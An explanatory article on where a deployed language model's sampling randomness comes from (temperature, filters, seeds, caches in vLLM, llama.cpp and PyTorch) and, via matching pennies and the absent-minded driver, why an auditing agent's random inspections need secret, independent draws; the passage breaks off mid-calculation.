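# Who controls a deployed language model's randomness, and who can predict its random choices

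## How a language model turns probabilities into a choice

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary, a word or word fragment, is to come next. To write an answer, the software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Chatbots work this way, and so do agents, which are language models that a company connects to other software so that their output triggers actions such as payments or inspections.

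Some decisions should be random. Auditors check a sample of files because checking all of them costs too much, and the sample deters cheating only if nobody can predict which files are in it. A company that gives this job to a language model therefore needs to know where the randomness comes from. The model only computes probabilities for the next token. Other software supplies a random number, which together with the probabilities determines which token is chosen.

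### From scores to probabilities

What the model computes directly is a list of scores called logits, one for each token. The list is long: Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, a paper on speeding up the choice of a token, give a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens for the open model Qwen3-8B. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

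$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j / T)}$$

$\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, a setting and not something the model computes.

Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast she drank" and only three tokens have any real chance. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.5 for "coffee", 0.3 for "tea" and 0.2 for "milk". Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as raising each of these probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 means squaring them, which sharpens the distribution to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Raising it to 2 means taking square roots, which flattens the distribution to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

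As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) describes this limit as a deterministic "one-hot" distribution. A temperature of exactly zero would make the formula divide by zero, so programs handle that setting separately. For these requests, vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, returns the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

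Many programs also filter the list before choosing. Top-k filtering keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p filtering keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With top-p at 0.7, "coffee" and "tea" remain, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, and "milk" cannot be chosen, whatever the random number is. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.generate.sampling* divides by the temperature, applies the two filters, applies the softmax and picks one token, all in a few lines of code.

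### From probabilities to one token

The textbook way to do the last step is inverse-transform sampling. This method lays the three probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "coffee" covers 0 to 0.5, "tea" covers 0.5 to 0.8 and "milk" covers 0.8 to 1. It then takes a random number, called the draw, that is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. A draw of 0.62 lands in the second segment, so the token is "tea". The segment for "tea" is 0.3 long, so draws land there 30% of the time, matching its probability.

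*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) notes that the method needs a fixed order of tokens. Putting "milk" first and "coffee" second changes the outcome of the same 0.62 draw to "coffee", even though the probabilities are unchanged.

The other common method is the exponential trick. The program draws a separate positive number $q_i$ for every token from an exponential distribution with mean 1 (small values are common, large ones rare), and picks the token with the largest $p_i/q_i$. If the three numbers are 0.9, 0.2 and 1.1, the ratios are about 0.56, 1.5 and 0.18, and the program picks "tea" again. This gives the right frequencies because $q_i/p_i$ behaves like the time until an alarm clock rings, where each clock rings at random with rate $p_i$. The token with the largest $p_i/q_i$ is the one whose clock rings first. Among independent clocks of this kind, the chance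 that a given one rings first is its share of the total rate, which is $p_i$ because the rates add up to 1.

Researchers usually write this method in logarithmic form, as the Gumbel-max trick. The program adds a noise term $g_i = -\log q_i$ to each temperature-scaled logit and picks the token with the largest sum. The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect which sum is largest. As Ruiz and colleagues stress, the program can therefore sample exactly from the probabilities without computing them. The trick also avoids the running total that inverse-transform sampling needs, and each token's sum can be calculated separately. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of small calculations in parallel, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason the trick is used in practice.

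Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) report in *Steganography Without Modification* that llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, uses inverse-transform sampling, and that vLLM uses the exponential trick. Both claims match the code. In *llama sampler*, a copy of the llama.cpp code, a standard C++ routine makes one draw from the list of probabilities. The native routine in vLLM's *topk topp sampler* fills a table with exponential random numbers and uses them with the probabilities to pick a token.

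Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used Python library, almost certainly uses the exponential trick when it runs on PyTorch and picks one token at a time. Mächtle and colleagues put it in the inverse-transform group instead, as do Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) in *DiFR*, a paper on checking whether a provider ran a model correctly. But a reply to chrisdoyle in *Sampling*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, says that the library relies on the sampling operations of PyTorch and similar toolkits, and the PyTorch operation is `torch.multinomial`. In *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, K. Frank explained that this operation divides the probabilities by exponential numbers and returns the largest. Frank also wrote the exponential trick by hand and compared it with the built-in operation on four lists of probabilities,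 with five seeds each. The two agreed all twenty times. A change to PyTorch's code, *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial (#86342)*, extended a fast path for single draws to ordinary processors, where previously it had covered Nvidia GPUs.

The two methods can turn the same probabilities and seed into different tokens, so anyone who wants to reproduce a choice needs to know which method was used. A single program may contain several methods. For example, vLLM can pass a request to FlashInfer, a faster library, when the request has a top-k or top-p filter and no seed of its own. FlashInfer uses rejection sampling, which means it proposes a token and tries again if the token fails a test. According to the documentation, its outputs match those of vLLM's native routine statistically, but the individual tokens may differ.

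### Generators and seeds

The random numbers nearly always come from a pseudorandom number generator, or generator for short. This is a deterministic algorithm that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random.

A toy generator takes a whole number from 0 to 15, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. It then repeats these steps with the result. Starting from the seed 11, it produces 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on. Dividing each by 16 gives the draws 0.625, 0.3125, 0.75 and 0.9375. If four people ask for the breakfast sentence in turn, inverse-transform sampling gives them "tea", "coffee", "tea" and "milk". Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can work out all four answers beforehand, even though they look haphazard.

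Real generators produce far longer streams with much better statistical properties. According to Mächtle and colleagues, llama.cpp uses the Mersenne Twister and vLLM uses Philox. Both are still deterministic, so any variation between runs has to come from the seed. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* lists some possible sources for the seed: the time of day, the processor's clock, another program, or a constant written into the source code.

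In llama.cpp the seed is a 32-bit number. If the user doesn't supply one, the code in *llama : move random seed generation to the samplers (#9398)* takes one from the computer's random device, or from the system clock if that device is not a true source of randomness. There are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, so with everything else held fixed, a fresh run can give at most that many different answers to a given prompt, however long the answers are.

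vLLM, which handles many requests together, gives each request that has a seed its own generator. Requests without a seed, described in a code comment as "the common case", draw their numbers from a shared stream, so the numbers a request gets depend on how far earlier requests have advanced that stream. On one type of AMD chip, if no request in the batch has a seed or a filter, the code can use a single list of exponential numbers for all of them, in which case two requests with identical probabilities get the same token.

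Reusing a seed can produce results that look like a bug. Abhishek started the PyTorch thread because he reset the generator to the same seed before sampling from each of four different lists and got item 13 every time. Item 1 was the most likely in all four lists, and item 13 had a probability of only 9 to 14 percent. The software was working correctly and produced the same exponential numbers each time because the seed was the same. The number for item 13 happened to be small enough for that item to be chosen from every list.

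### What fixes an output

Put these pieces together and the output $y$ of a language model is a function of five things:

$$y = F(\text{weights}, \text{input}, \text{settings}, \text{seed}, \text{arithmetic})$$

The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. The input is all the text that goes into the model, including instructions the user may never see. The settings are the temperature, the filters and the sampling method. The seed determines the random draws, but predicting them also requires knowing how much of the random stream earlier requests have used. The arithmetic includes the precision of the numbers and the order in which the hardware adds them, which can affect the result because computers round at each step. Each token joins the input for the next one, so the function covers the whole answer.

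Karvonen and colleagues use nearly the same list to define what a provider must hold fixed for someone else to check its work. In their tests, when the provider and checker shared a seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates. The mismatches come from small rounding differences in the logits.

A model can, to a degree, produce its own random numbers by working through a generator step by step in its answer. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more reproduced the output of a simple generator with over 90% accuracy. But the prompt contained both the generator's code and the seed, so the randomness still came from outside the model. An instruction to "choose at random" is also just input, which can change the probabilities but cannot make the draw.

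### The operator, the host and the opponent

Suppose a company deploys an agent that reads each expense claim from its staff and answers with one of two tokens, "inspect" or "approve". If the answer is "inspect", a human accountant asks for the receipts. The company can't afford to do this for every claim, so it instructs the agent to inspect each one with probability 1/5. A model with such instructions may not actually put 0.2 on "inspect", but we assume here that it does at temperature 1.

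With inverse-transform sampling and "inspect" first in the order, the agent inspects a claim when the draw is below 0.2 and approves it otherwise. The inspection rate depends on the settings as well as the model. At temperature 1, the odds are four to one against inspection. At temperature 0.5 they are sixteen to one, and the agent inspects about 6% of claims, while at temperature 2 they are two to one, and it inspects a third. A top-p filter of 0.75 removes "inspect" altogether, because "approve" has a probability of 0.8 and reaches the threshold alone. The agent then approves every claim, even though the model and its instructions haven't changed.

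Three parties have a stake in the draw. The operator is whoever deploys the model and sets its sampling options, here the company. The host is whoever runs the servers and the inference software. The company may do this itself or rent the service from a cloud provider, in which case the generator runs on a machine the company never sees. The opponent is anyone who gains by predicting or steering the choice, here an employee who wants to inflate a claim and to know which claims will go through unchecked.

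Each of these parties knows or controls different parts of the function. The operator writes the instructions and picks the temperature. The host controls the arithmetic and the generator, and also the seed unless the operator sends one with the request. If the model is open, everyone has the weights. The employee starts with little else but writes the claim, which is part of the input.

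## What a random choice needs: unpredictability and independence

If each draw has a 1/5 chance of landing on "inspect", the expense agent inspects about the right share of claims, but staff may still be able to predict which ones. Suppose a clerk does the job instead by drawing from a bag of five balls, one of them red, where red means "inspect". If the clerk draws a ball for every claim number in the morning and pins the results to the wall, staff can see that numbers 3 and 9 will be inspected and save their honest claims for those. If the clerk instead draws a single ball in secret each morning and applies it to all of that day's claims, nobody can predict the result beforehand, but the company inspects nothing on about four days out of five, and once the first claim goes through uninspected, everyone knows that the rest will too.

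Unpredictability means that an opponent cannot guess the outcome better than the stated probabilities allow. Independence means that knowing the outcome of one draw doesn't help anyone predict another. The clerk who pins up the results makes independent draws, but an opponent can predict them. The clerk with the single secret ball is unpredictable at the start of the day, but the outcomes are never independent.

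### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which a player needs to be unpredictable. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then show it. Even wins Odd's penny if the two match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. The table lists Even's payoff first.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
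| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose Even shows heads with probability $q$. If Odd shows tails, Odd wins whenever Even shows heads, so Odd's average payoff is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$. If Odd shows heads, the average payoff is $1 - 2q$. When $q$ is 3/4, Odd can show tails every time and gain half a penny per round on average. Odd can profit from one of the two choices unless $q$ is 1/2, in which case both have an average payoff of zero.

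An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. This game has only one. If $q$ were above 1/2, Odd's best reply would be to always play tails. Even's best reply to that is also to always play tails, which would make $q$ zero, a contradiction. If $q$ were below 1/2, Odd would always play heads, Even would do the same, and $q$ would be one, again a contradiction. So Even must play exactly 50:50, and the same argument with the roles swapped shows that Odd must too. *Matching Pennies*, an entry in an online glossary of game theory, gives the same equilibrium, with an expected payoff of zero for both players.

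The even split comes from the symmetry of the payoffs. Suppose that Even instead wins 2 for a pair of heads and nothing for a pair of tails, and still loses 1 when the pennies differ. If Even shows heads with probability $q$, Even's average payoff is $3q - 1$ when Odd shows heads and $-q$ when Odd shows tails. Even's worst-case average is highest when these are equal, at $q = 1/4$. At that probability, Even loses a quarter of a penny per round on average, whatever Odd does. A company could calculate an inspection rate in a similar way, with the cost of an inspection and the penalty for a false claim among the payoffs.

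In the original game, Even can announce that it will toss a fair coin without giving Odd any advantage. But if Odd knows how the coin landed, Odd can show the opposite side and win every round. Even's average payoff then drops from 0 to −1, which is as bad as always showing heads against an opponent who has noticed. An opponent who guesses the toss correctly only 60% of the time still gains an average of 0.2 per round.

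Even is in this position when using a generator whose seed Odd knows. Over a thousand rounds, Even's pennies come up heads about half the time, and a statistician may find nothing wrong with the record. But Odd can use the seed to predict every choice and win every round. A test of the outcomes alone can't establish unpredictability, because unpredictability depends on what the opponent knows.

### The absent-minded driver

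Some problems call for random choices even when there is no opponent. The best-known example is in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He is absent-minded, so at an exit he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

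Without randomness he has two plans. If he plans to exit, he takes the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to drive on, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. To get home he would have to drive on at the first exit and leave at the second, which he can't do because the exits look the same to him.

Now let him make a separate random draw at each exit and drive on with probability $p$. He leaves at the first exit with probability $1-p$, for a payoff of 0. He passes the first and leaves at the second with probability $p(1-p)$, for a payoff of 4. He passes both with probability $p^2$, for a payoff of 1. On average he gets

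$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The slope of this curve is $4 - 6p$, which is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the payoff is $8/3 - 4/3 = 4/3$. Out of nine trips, he gets home on two, reaches the motel on four and ends up in the disastrous area on three, on average. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is almost as good, at 1.25, and both beat the best he can do without randomness.

The result depends on the draws being separate. Suppose he rolls a die once, in the bar, and obeys the result at both exits. With probability $p$ he drives on twice and gets 1, and otherwise he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. He never gets home, because that takes a different action at each exit. His average payoff is $p$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only if he always drives on. With $p$ at 2/3 he averages 2/3, half his average with separate draws at the same probability.

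The driver doesn't need to keep his draws secret, because nobody gains by predicting his route. Suppose he uses the toy generator from the breakfast example and drives on when the draw is below 2/3. Seed 11 gives draws of 0.625 and 0.3125, which take him to the motel, and seed 10 gives 0.3125 and 0.75, which take him home. He could make the seed public without losing anything. But if he resets the generator to the same seed at every exit, he gets the same draw twice, much as Abhishek got item 13 from four different lists, and his payoff is again at most 1.

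Piccione and Rubinstein studied a different puzzle, which is whether the driver would stick to his plan. Suppose he has no random device and has decided to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving is then worth 2 on average, so he wants to change his mind. Randomizing doesn't remove the problem. Under the plan with $p = 2/3$, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he thinks the probability that it is the first is 3/5. If he could choose a new $p$ at that point, for this exit and any later one, he would choose 1/3.

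Researchers disagree about whether this is a real paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's considerations at the bar and at the exit differ but are not inconsistent. The dispute matters less for a deployed agent because its operator writes the instructions beforehand, like the driver planning in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they still consider committing to the best plan the right rule.

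### One draw at the start, or one at every decision

Game theorists distinguish the two ways of randomizing that the driver tried. A pure strategy is a complete plan, with one action for every situation the player can tell apart. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such plans. The player draws one plan at the start and then follows it. With a behaviour strategy, the player makes a separate, independent random draw at each decision. Thompson (1952) already drew this distinction in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a research memorandum for the RAND Corporation.

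The driver has only two pure strategies, worth 0 and 1. A mixed strategy is worth a weighted average of the two, so it can't be worth more than 1. The plan worth 4/3 is a behaviour strategy.

Usually the choice between them makes no difference. Suppose a driver with a good memory, who can tell the exits apart, draws one of three plans: leave at the first exit with probability 0.2, leave at the second with probability 0.5, or drive past both with probability 0.3. He can get the same probabilities by deciding at each exit instead, driving past the first with probability 0.8 and leaving at the second with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. His chance of getting home is then 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, as before. In general, at each decision the player considers only the plans that fit everything he has done so far, and chooses each action with its share of their total probability.

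Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this works in any game with perfect recall, which means that players remember what they knew and what they chose at each of their earlier moves. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, state his theorem in both directions: a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point in the game with the same probability. They credit Kuhn with both directions, though most textbooks give only the one that starts from perfect recall. A year before Kuhn's paper came out, Thompson credited him with that direction and proved the other himself.

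The recipe requires memory, because a player who has forgotten an earlier choice can't pick out the plans that fit it. Suppose the company wants its agent to inspect either both of an employee's January and February claims or neither, each with probability 1/2, because the receipts only make sense side by side. A mixed strategy does this with one coin toss that settles both months. An agent that remembers its January choice can also do it step by step, by tossing a coin in January and repeating the choice in February. An agent that has forgotten January must toss again, and because the two tosses are independent, it inspects exactly one of the claims half the time.

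The opposite is true for the driver, whose behaviour strategy achieves something that no mixed strategy can. Piccione and Rubinstein call his kind of forgetting absentmindedness, in which a single trip can bring the player twice to what looks to him like the same situation. They credit John Isbell with the proof, published in 1957, that a lone decision maker can gain from randomizing only under this condition.

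This is because, without absentmindedness, no course of events uses the same decision probability twice, so with everything else held fixed, the average payoff is a straight line in that probability. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, 0 or 1, where there is no randomness. The driver uses his $p$ once at each exit, which puts a square in $4p - 3p^2$ and allows the peak to lie in between. Conversely, any problem with absentmindedness can be given payoffs that make randomizing better than every pure strategy. Suppose an outcome that requires different actions in two situations that look the same has a payoff of 1, and every other outcome has a payoff of 0. No pure strategy can reach that outcome, but a player who randomizes each time sometimes will.

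Most real software has some memory but not perfect recall. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, studied players that are automata with finite memory. Kuhn's equivalence relies on unlimited memory of past observations, so it does not hold for them. What these players can achieve depends on which parts of the automaton make random choices.

### Why stateless calls resemble the driver

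Software often sends requests to a language model as stateless calls, which the model answers with no memory of earlier requests. If the expense agent works this way, the call for the hundredth claim contains the same instructions as the call for the first, and no record of the claims in between. Suppose an employee submits the same false taxi claim twice. Because the two inputs are identical, the model computes the same probabilities both times, apart from small numerical differences, and nothing in the input shows which submission it is. The agent is in the same position as the driver at an exit, and only the random draw can make its two answers differ.

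If each copy of the claim gets a fresh draw, the chance that five copies all escape inspection is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. For twenty copies it is about 1%. If all the copies share one draw, the chance is 80% however many there are. A response cache, which returns an earlier answer to a repeated request without running the model, has the same effect. Reusing a draw also makes later choices predictable. Once the first copy is approved, the employee knows that every later copy will pass, even without knowing the seed.

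Isbell's interpretation of forgetful players suits language models better than the story of the driver does. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, the decision maker is an organization of many agents with the same interests, who act on different occasions. They can't communicate well, or the organization has to keep their instructions simple. Thompson likewise imagined a "player" that is really a team whose members can't talk during the game. A hundred stateless calls are a team of this kind, since they are separate runs with the same instructions and none of them has forgotten anything.

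The team may not have any coins to flip. Piccione and Rubinstein object to the idea that a theory of rational choice should always let the driver randomize. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to their critics, they write that "the availability of random elements is not at all obvious". Whether a language model has random elements available depends on the software around it.

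The resemblance ends when the inputs differ. Piccione and Rubinstein forbid their driver any outside help in keeping track of the exits, but the company can put a claim number or a log of past decisions into the input. A driver who could read exit numbers would take the second exit every time and collect 4, without needing a coin. But memory doesn't replace randomness against an opponent. An agent that sees claim numbers could inspect every fifth claim, which is exactly the right rate, but an employee who spotted the pattern could send a false claim right after each inspection.

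### Two copies and two doors

The driver can still get to the motel if his draws are shared, but other problems have no such fallback. Suppose two identical copies of a program must each choose door A or door B, and succeed only if they choose different doors. They see the same input and can't communicate, so any rule without randomness sends them both to the same door.

If two copies each have their own coin and pick door A with probability $p$, they succeed in choosing different doors with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, where they succeed half the time and ten attempts all fail only about once in a thousand times. If they share a coin, they always choose the same door and fail, whatever $p$ is, even if someone tosses the coin again before each attempt.

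The copies need some difference between them, and a random draw is only one way to supply it. If the program gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, copy 1 can take door A and copy 2 can take door B without a coin. Numbering the copies also makes a shared coin useful, because copy 1 can take the door that the coin flip selects and copy 2 can take the other. They succeed every time, and an outsider who can't see the coin doesn't know which copy is behind which door.

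The same thing happens in Itzhak Gilboa's version of the driver problem, which Piccione and Rubinstein discuss in their reply. Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom is equally likely to face the first exit. If one always leaves and the other always drives on, half the trips end at home and half in the disastrous area, for an average of 2. The original driver can't do that well, because he is the same man at both exits and only his random draws can make him act differently at each.

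### Secret or known, fresh or shared

For any deployment, then, it matters whether an opponent knows the seed and whatever else is needed to use it, and whether each decision gets its own draw. The table sorts the three problems by these two conditions. A problem survives if the player can still do as well as with separate, secret draws.

The matching pennies example has only one round, so there is only one draw to keep secret. If Even and Odd played more rounds and Even reused that draw, Odd would know it from the second round on. An opponent can also try to work out an unknown seed from the outcomes of earlier rounds. The expense agent needs a secret seed because the employee is an opponent, and it needs fresh draws because it decides on many claims.

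| | A fresh draw for each decision | One draw shared by all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed secret | All three survive. Even breaks even, the driver averages 4/3, and the two copies succeed half the time. | Only matching pennies survives. The driver gets at most 1, and the copies never succeed. |
| Seed known to the opponent | The driver and the two doors survive, with the same results as above. Even loses a penny every round. | None survives. Even loses a penny every round, the driver gets at most 1, and the copies never succeed. |

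## Temperature zero, fixed seeds and stored answers

Programmers want to be able to repeat a run exactly so they can find faults, and companies want the same question to get the same answer every time. The settings that serve these aims interfere with an agent that is meant to choose at random. Some stop it from randomizing, while others apply the same draw to many claims or make its draws easy to predict.

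### Temperature

At temperature zero, the software uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token instead of sampling. The expense agent still assigns probabilities of 0.8 to "approve" and 0.2 to "inspect", as instructed, so it approves every claim. An employee can predict this without knowing any seed. The same setting sends both copies of the two-door program to the same door and limits the absent-minded driver to a payoff of at most 1.

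The probability of "inspect" would vary across real claims, perhaps from 0.1 for a sandwich to 0.6 for a helicopter ride. At temperature zero, the agent inspects every claim where that probability is above 0.5 and no others. That may be a sensible rule, but an employee who gets one false claim through can reuse its wording. Rounding differences on a busy server sometimes change the choice when two options are nearly tied, but they can't make the agent choose an option with a probability of 0.2.

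Low temperatures above zero are not much better. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, gave 0.8 as an example for more random output and 0.2 for "more focused and deterministic" output. The odds against inspection are four to one at temperature 1 and $4^{1/T}$ to one at temperature $T$, so the agent inspects 15% of claims at 0.8 and about 0.1% at 0.2.

A 50/50 choice is the exception, because odds of one to one stay the same at any temperature above zero. Even could play matching pennies at temperature 0.2 without any disadvantage if the model gives heads and tails exactly equal probabilities. But a low temperature magnifies any error. If the model puts 0.55 on heads, it chooses heads 73% of the time at temperature 0.2, which Odd can exploit.

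Temperature does not change where the random draws come from. If an opponent knows the seed, or several claims share a draw, raising the temperature changes the odds of inspection but solves neither problem.

### Filters and logit bias

When a model chooses between two tokens, top-p filtering does nothing until the threshold drops below the probability of the likelier token, and then it removes the other one entirely. This is why a threshold of 0.75 stopped the expense agent from inspecting anything. Rare options are the most easily removed. If an agent should inspect 2% of claims, any threshold below 0.98 ends its inspections, including 0.95, which hardly changes ordinary prose.

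Lowering the temperature can make the filter remove an option it would otherwise keep, because programs such as OLMo-core divide by the temperature before they filter. With a threshold of 0.9, both of the expense agent's options remain at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "approve" rises to 0.94, which exceeds the threshold on its own, so the filter removes the other option and the agent's inspection rate falls to zero instead of the 6% that the temperature alone would produce.

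Top-k filtering with $k = 1$ is the same as greedy decoding. Any larger $k$ leaves a choice between two tokens unchanged, but two options may be spread over more than two tokens. Suppose the model splits the 0.2 probability of inspecting evenly between the separate tokens "inspect" and "Inspect". With $k = 2$, the program keeps "approve" and only one of the spellings, and after rescaling the agent inspects 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of claims. A top-p threshold of 0.85 has the same effect. An operator who checks only that inspections still happen would not notice that almost half of them are missing.

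Some interfaces also let the operator change a token's logit directly. OpenAI's reference page describes a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the software adds to the logit before sampling. At temperature 1, a bias of $b$ multiplies the odds of that token by $e^b$. If a model is told to inspect with probability 0.2 but puts 0.3 on "inspect", a bias of −0.54 can correct the error. With a bias near −100 or 100, the agent inspects nothing or everything.

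### One seed for every request

A request can carry its own seed. Suppose the company sends seed 11 with every claim, and the agent's answer is a single token. The toy generator then restarts for each claim and produces the same first draw, 0.625, which is above 0.2, so the agent approves every claim. Seeds 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a first draw below 0.2 and would make the agent inspect every claim, while the other twelve seeds lead to no inspections. With a good generator, about one seed in five would lead to inspection, so the rate would be right on average over all possible seeds, but the company uses only one of them.

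The company is like the clerk who draws one ball each morning and applies it to all of that day's claims, except that the company does not make a new draw each day.

If the model's probabilities differ between claims, the fixed draw acts as a cut-off. With a draw of 0.625, the agent inspects the claims on which the model puts more than 0.625 on "inspect", and no others. The exponential trick leads to the same kind of rule. Let $p$ be the probability of "inspect", and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the exponential numbers for "inspect" and "approve". The agent inspects a claim if

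$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{q_1}{q_2}$$

The seed fixes the right-hand side, so the outcome depends only on $p$. Temperature zero is the same kind of rule with a cut-off of 0.5, and a fixed seed sets a different cut-off.

The employee can exploit this without learning the seed. Once one claim passes without inspection, any claim for which the model assigns "inspect" the same or a lower probability will also pass, until the company changes the seed.

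Using a different seed for each claim removes the shared draw, but the choices are still predictable if the employee can work out the seeds. If the operator uses claim numbers, which never repeat, the agent with the toy generator would inspect claims 3, 6 and 9 and approve the others up to 15. The employee can also see the claim numbers and work out the same list.

### One seed for the whole server

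A server may instead use its own seed once, when it starts. Requests then take successive numbers from a single stream, so the claims no longer all get the same decision. Starting from 11, the toy generator produces draws below 0.2 at places 7, 8, 9 and 14 out of the first sixteen, and the agent inspects those claims. They make up a quarter of the claims rather than a fifth because the toy generator has only sixteen possible values. But if the company restarts the server with the same seed every morning, the agent inspects the same places in the queue every day, and staff who notice can send their false claims at other times.

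vLLM has a seed of this kind. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, as it stood in September 2026, the seed is 0 unless the operator chooses another number, and results stay consistent from one run to the next even above temperature zero. The operator can't leave the seed unset. The reason is technical: vLLM may divide a model among several processes, known as workers, and these have to pick the same tokens in techniques such as speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens cheaply and then checks them together.

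Anyone who reads the documentation therefore knows the seed of a server whose operator left the default settings in place. On a busy server, knowing the seed isn't enough for the employee to predict an inspection, because they can't see how much of the shared stream other requests have used. vLLM also does not guarantee reproducible results by default. A small server that handles only expense claims, one at a time, is much closer to the toy example.

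The default seed can also lead separate servers to make the same choices. If a company starts two identical vLLM servers and leaves the seed at 0 on both, they begin with the same stream of random numbers. Two copies of the two-door program, one on each server, would pick the same door if each copy's request were the first its server handled. An operator can prevent this by giving each server a different seed.

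The seed can also affect the operator's own program. vLLM uses it to seed the general-purpose random number generators of Python and NumPy, a library for numerical work. This normally doesn't affect the operator's program, because vLLM runs in separate processes. But one way to get repeatable results when running vLLM without a server is to turn that separation off. If the program then uses Python's `random` module to pick claims for inspection, vLLM's seed determines the numbers it gets, even though the model plays no part in the choice.

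### Reasoning before the decision

Many agents write out their reasoning before the decision. With inverse-transform sampling, each token normally uses one draw, so the length of the reasoning determines which draw is used for the decision. Suppose again that every request starts from seed 11. After six tokens of reasoning, the decision uses the seventh draw, which is 0, and the agent inspects. After nine tokens, it uses the tenth draw, which is 0.8125, and the agent approves. Two claims with reasoning of different lengths can therefore have different outcomes even if the model gives "inspect" a probability of 0.2 for both.

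Some of the link remains, because two identical claims with the same seed still lead to the same reasoning, length and decision, apart from rounding differences. Different claims can also share a draw. If the lengths spread evenly over 200 values, two given claims have a 1/200 chance of doing so, but a hundred claims contain 4,950 pairs, so about 25 pairs can be expected to share one. If the company's software fixes an output format with the decision before the reasons, every decision uses the same draw again and the benefit is lost.

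llama.cpp can make fewer random draws than it generates tokens. Mächtle and colleagues point out that when a top-p filter leaves a single candidate, llama.cpp returns it without making a draw. In their example, the text so far is "The 44th U.S. president was Barack", and the next token is almost certainly "Obama". Two pieces of reasoning with the same length can therefore use different numbers of draws.

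The agent's reasoning may also determine the decision before the agent states it. If the agent has just written that the receipt looks routine and needs no check, "approve" follows with a probability close to 1. The randomness is then in the earlier draws that produced that sentence. Nothing guarantees that such sentences appear for four claims in five, so the operator has to measure the inspection rate over whole answers. However long the reasoning is, someone who has the seed and can rerun the model may be able to reproduce every step.

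### Response caches

A response cache saves time and money by returning earlier answers. When it returns one, the model doesn't sample a new one, even if the temperature is high and the source of random numbers is perfect.

An exact-match cache returns a stored answer only when the new request is identical to an old one. A claim number in the input is enough to make every request different. A similarity-based (semantic) cache is harder to avoid. It converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a stored answer when the new list is close enough to an old one. A different claim number hardly changes the list, so the cache may still return the old answer.

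Similarity-based caching gives the employee an easy way to cheat. The employee first sends an honest taxi claim for 20 euros. If the agent approves it, the cache stores "approve", and the employee sends a false claim for 60 euros in nearly the same words. If the agent inspects the honest claim, the accountant finds nothing wrong, and the employee tries again with another honest claim that is different enough to get a fresh draw. The employee needs an average of 1.25 honest claims to get an approval, and none of them carries any risk. Keeping the seed secret doesn't prevent this, because the employee sees the outcome of the draw before sending the false claim.

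A cache may answer only some repeated requests, because stored answers expire or requests go to several servers. Suppose each later copy of a false claim receives the first copy's answer with probability $h$ and otherwise gets a fresh draw. If the first copy escapes inspection, each later one escapes with probability $0.8 + 0.2h$. At $h = 1/2$, twenty copies all escape with probability $0.8 \times 0.9^{19}$, or about 11%, compared with 1% without a cache.

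### The driver with a cache

We use the absent-minded driver problem to calculate how much caching it takes to make randomizing useless when there is no opponent. This calculation is ours, not Piccione and Rubinstein's. At the first exit, the driver makes a draw and drives on with probability $p$. At the second, a cache returns his first answer with probability $h$, and otherwise he draws again with the same $p$.

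He only reaches the second exit if his first answer was to drive on, so a cached answer always takes him past it to the motel. To get home he needs to drive on, miss the cache and then draw "exit", which happens with probability $p(1-h)(1-p)$ and pays 4. He reaches the motel with probability $p\,(h + (1-h)p)$, which pays 1. On average he gets

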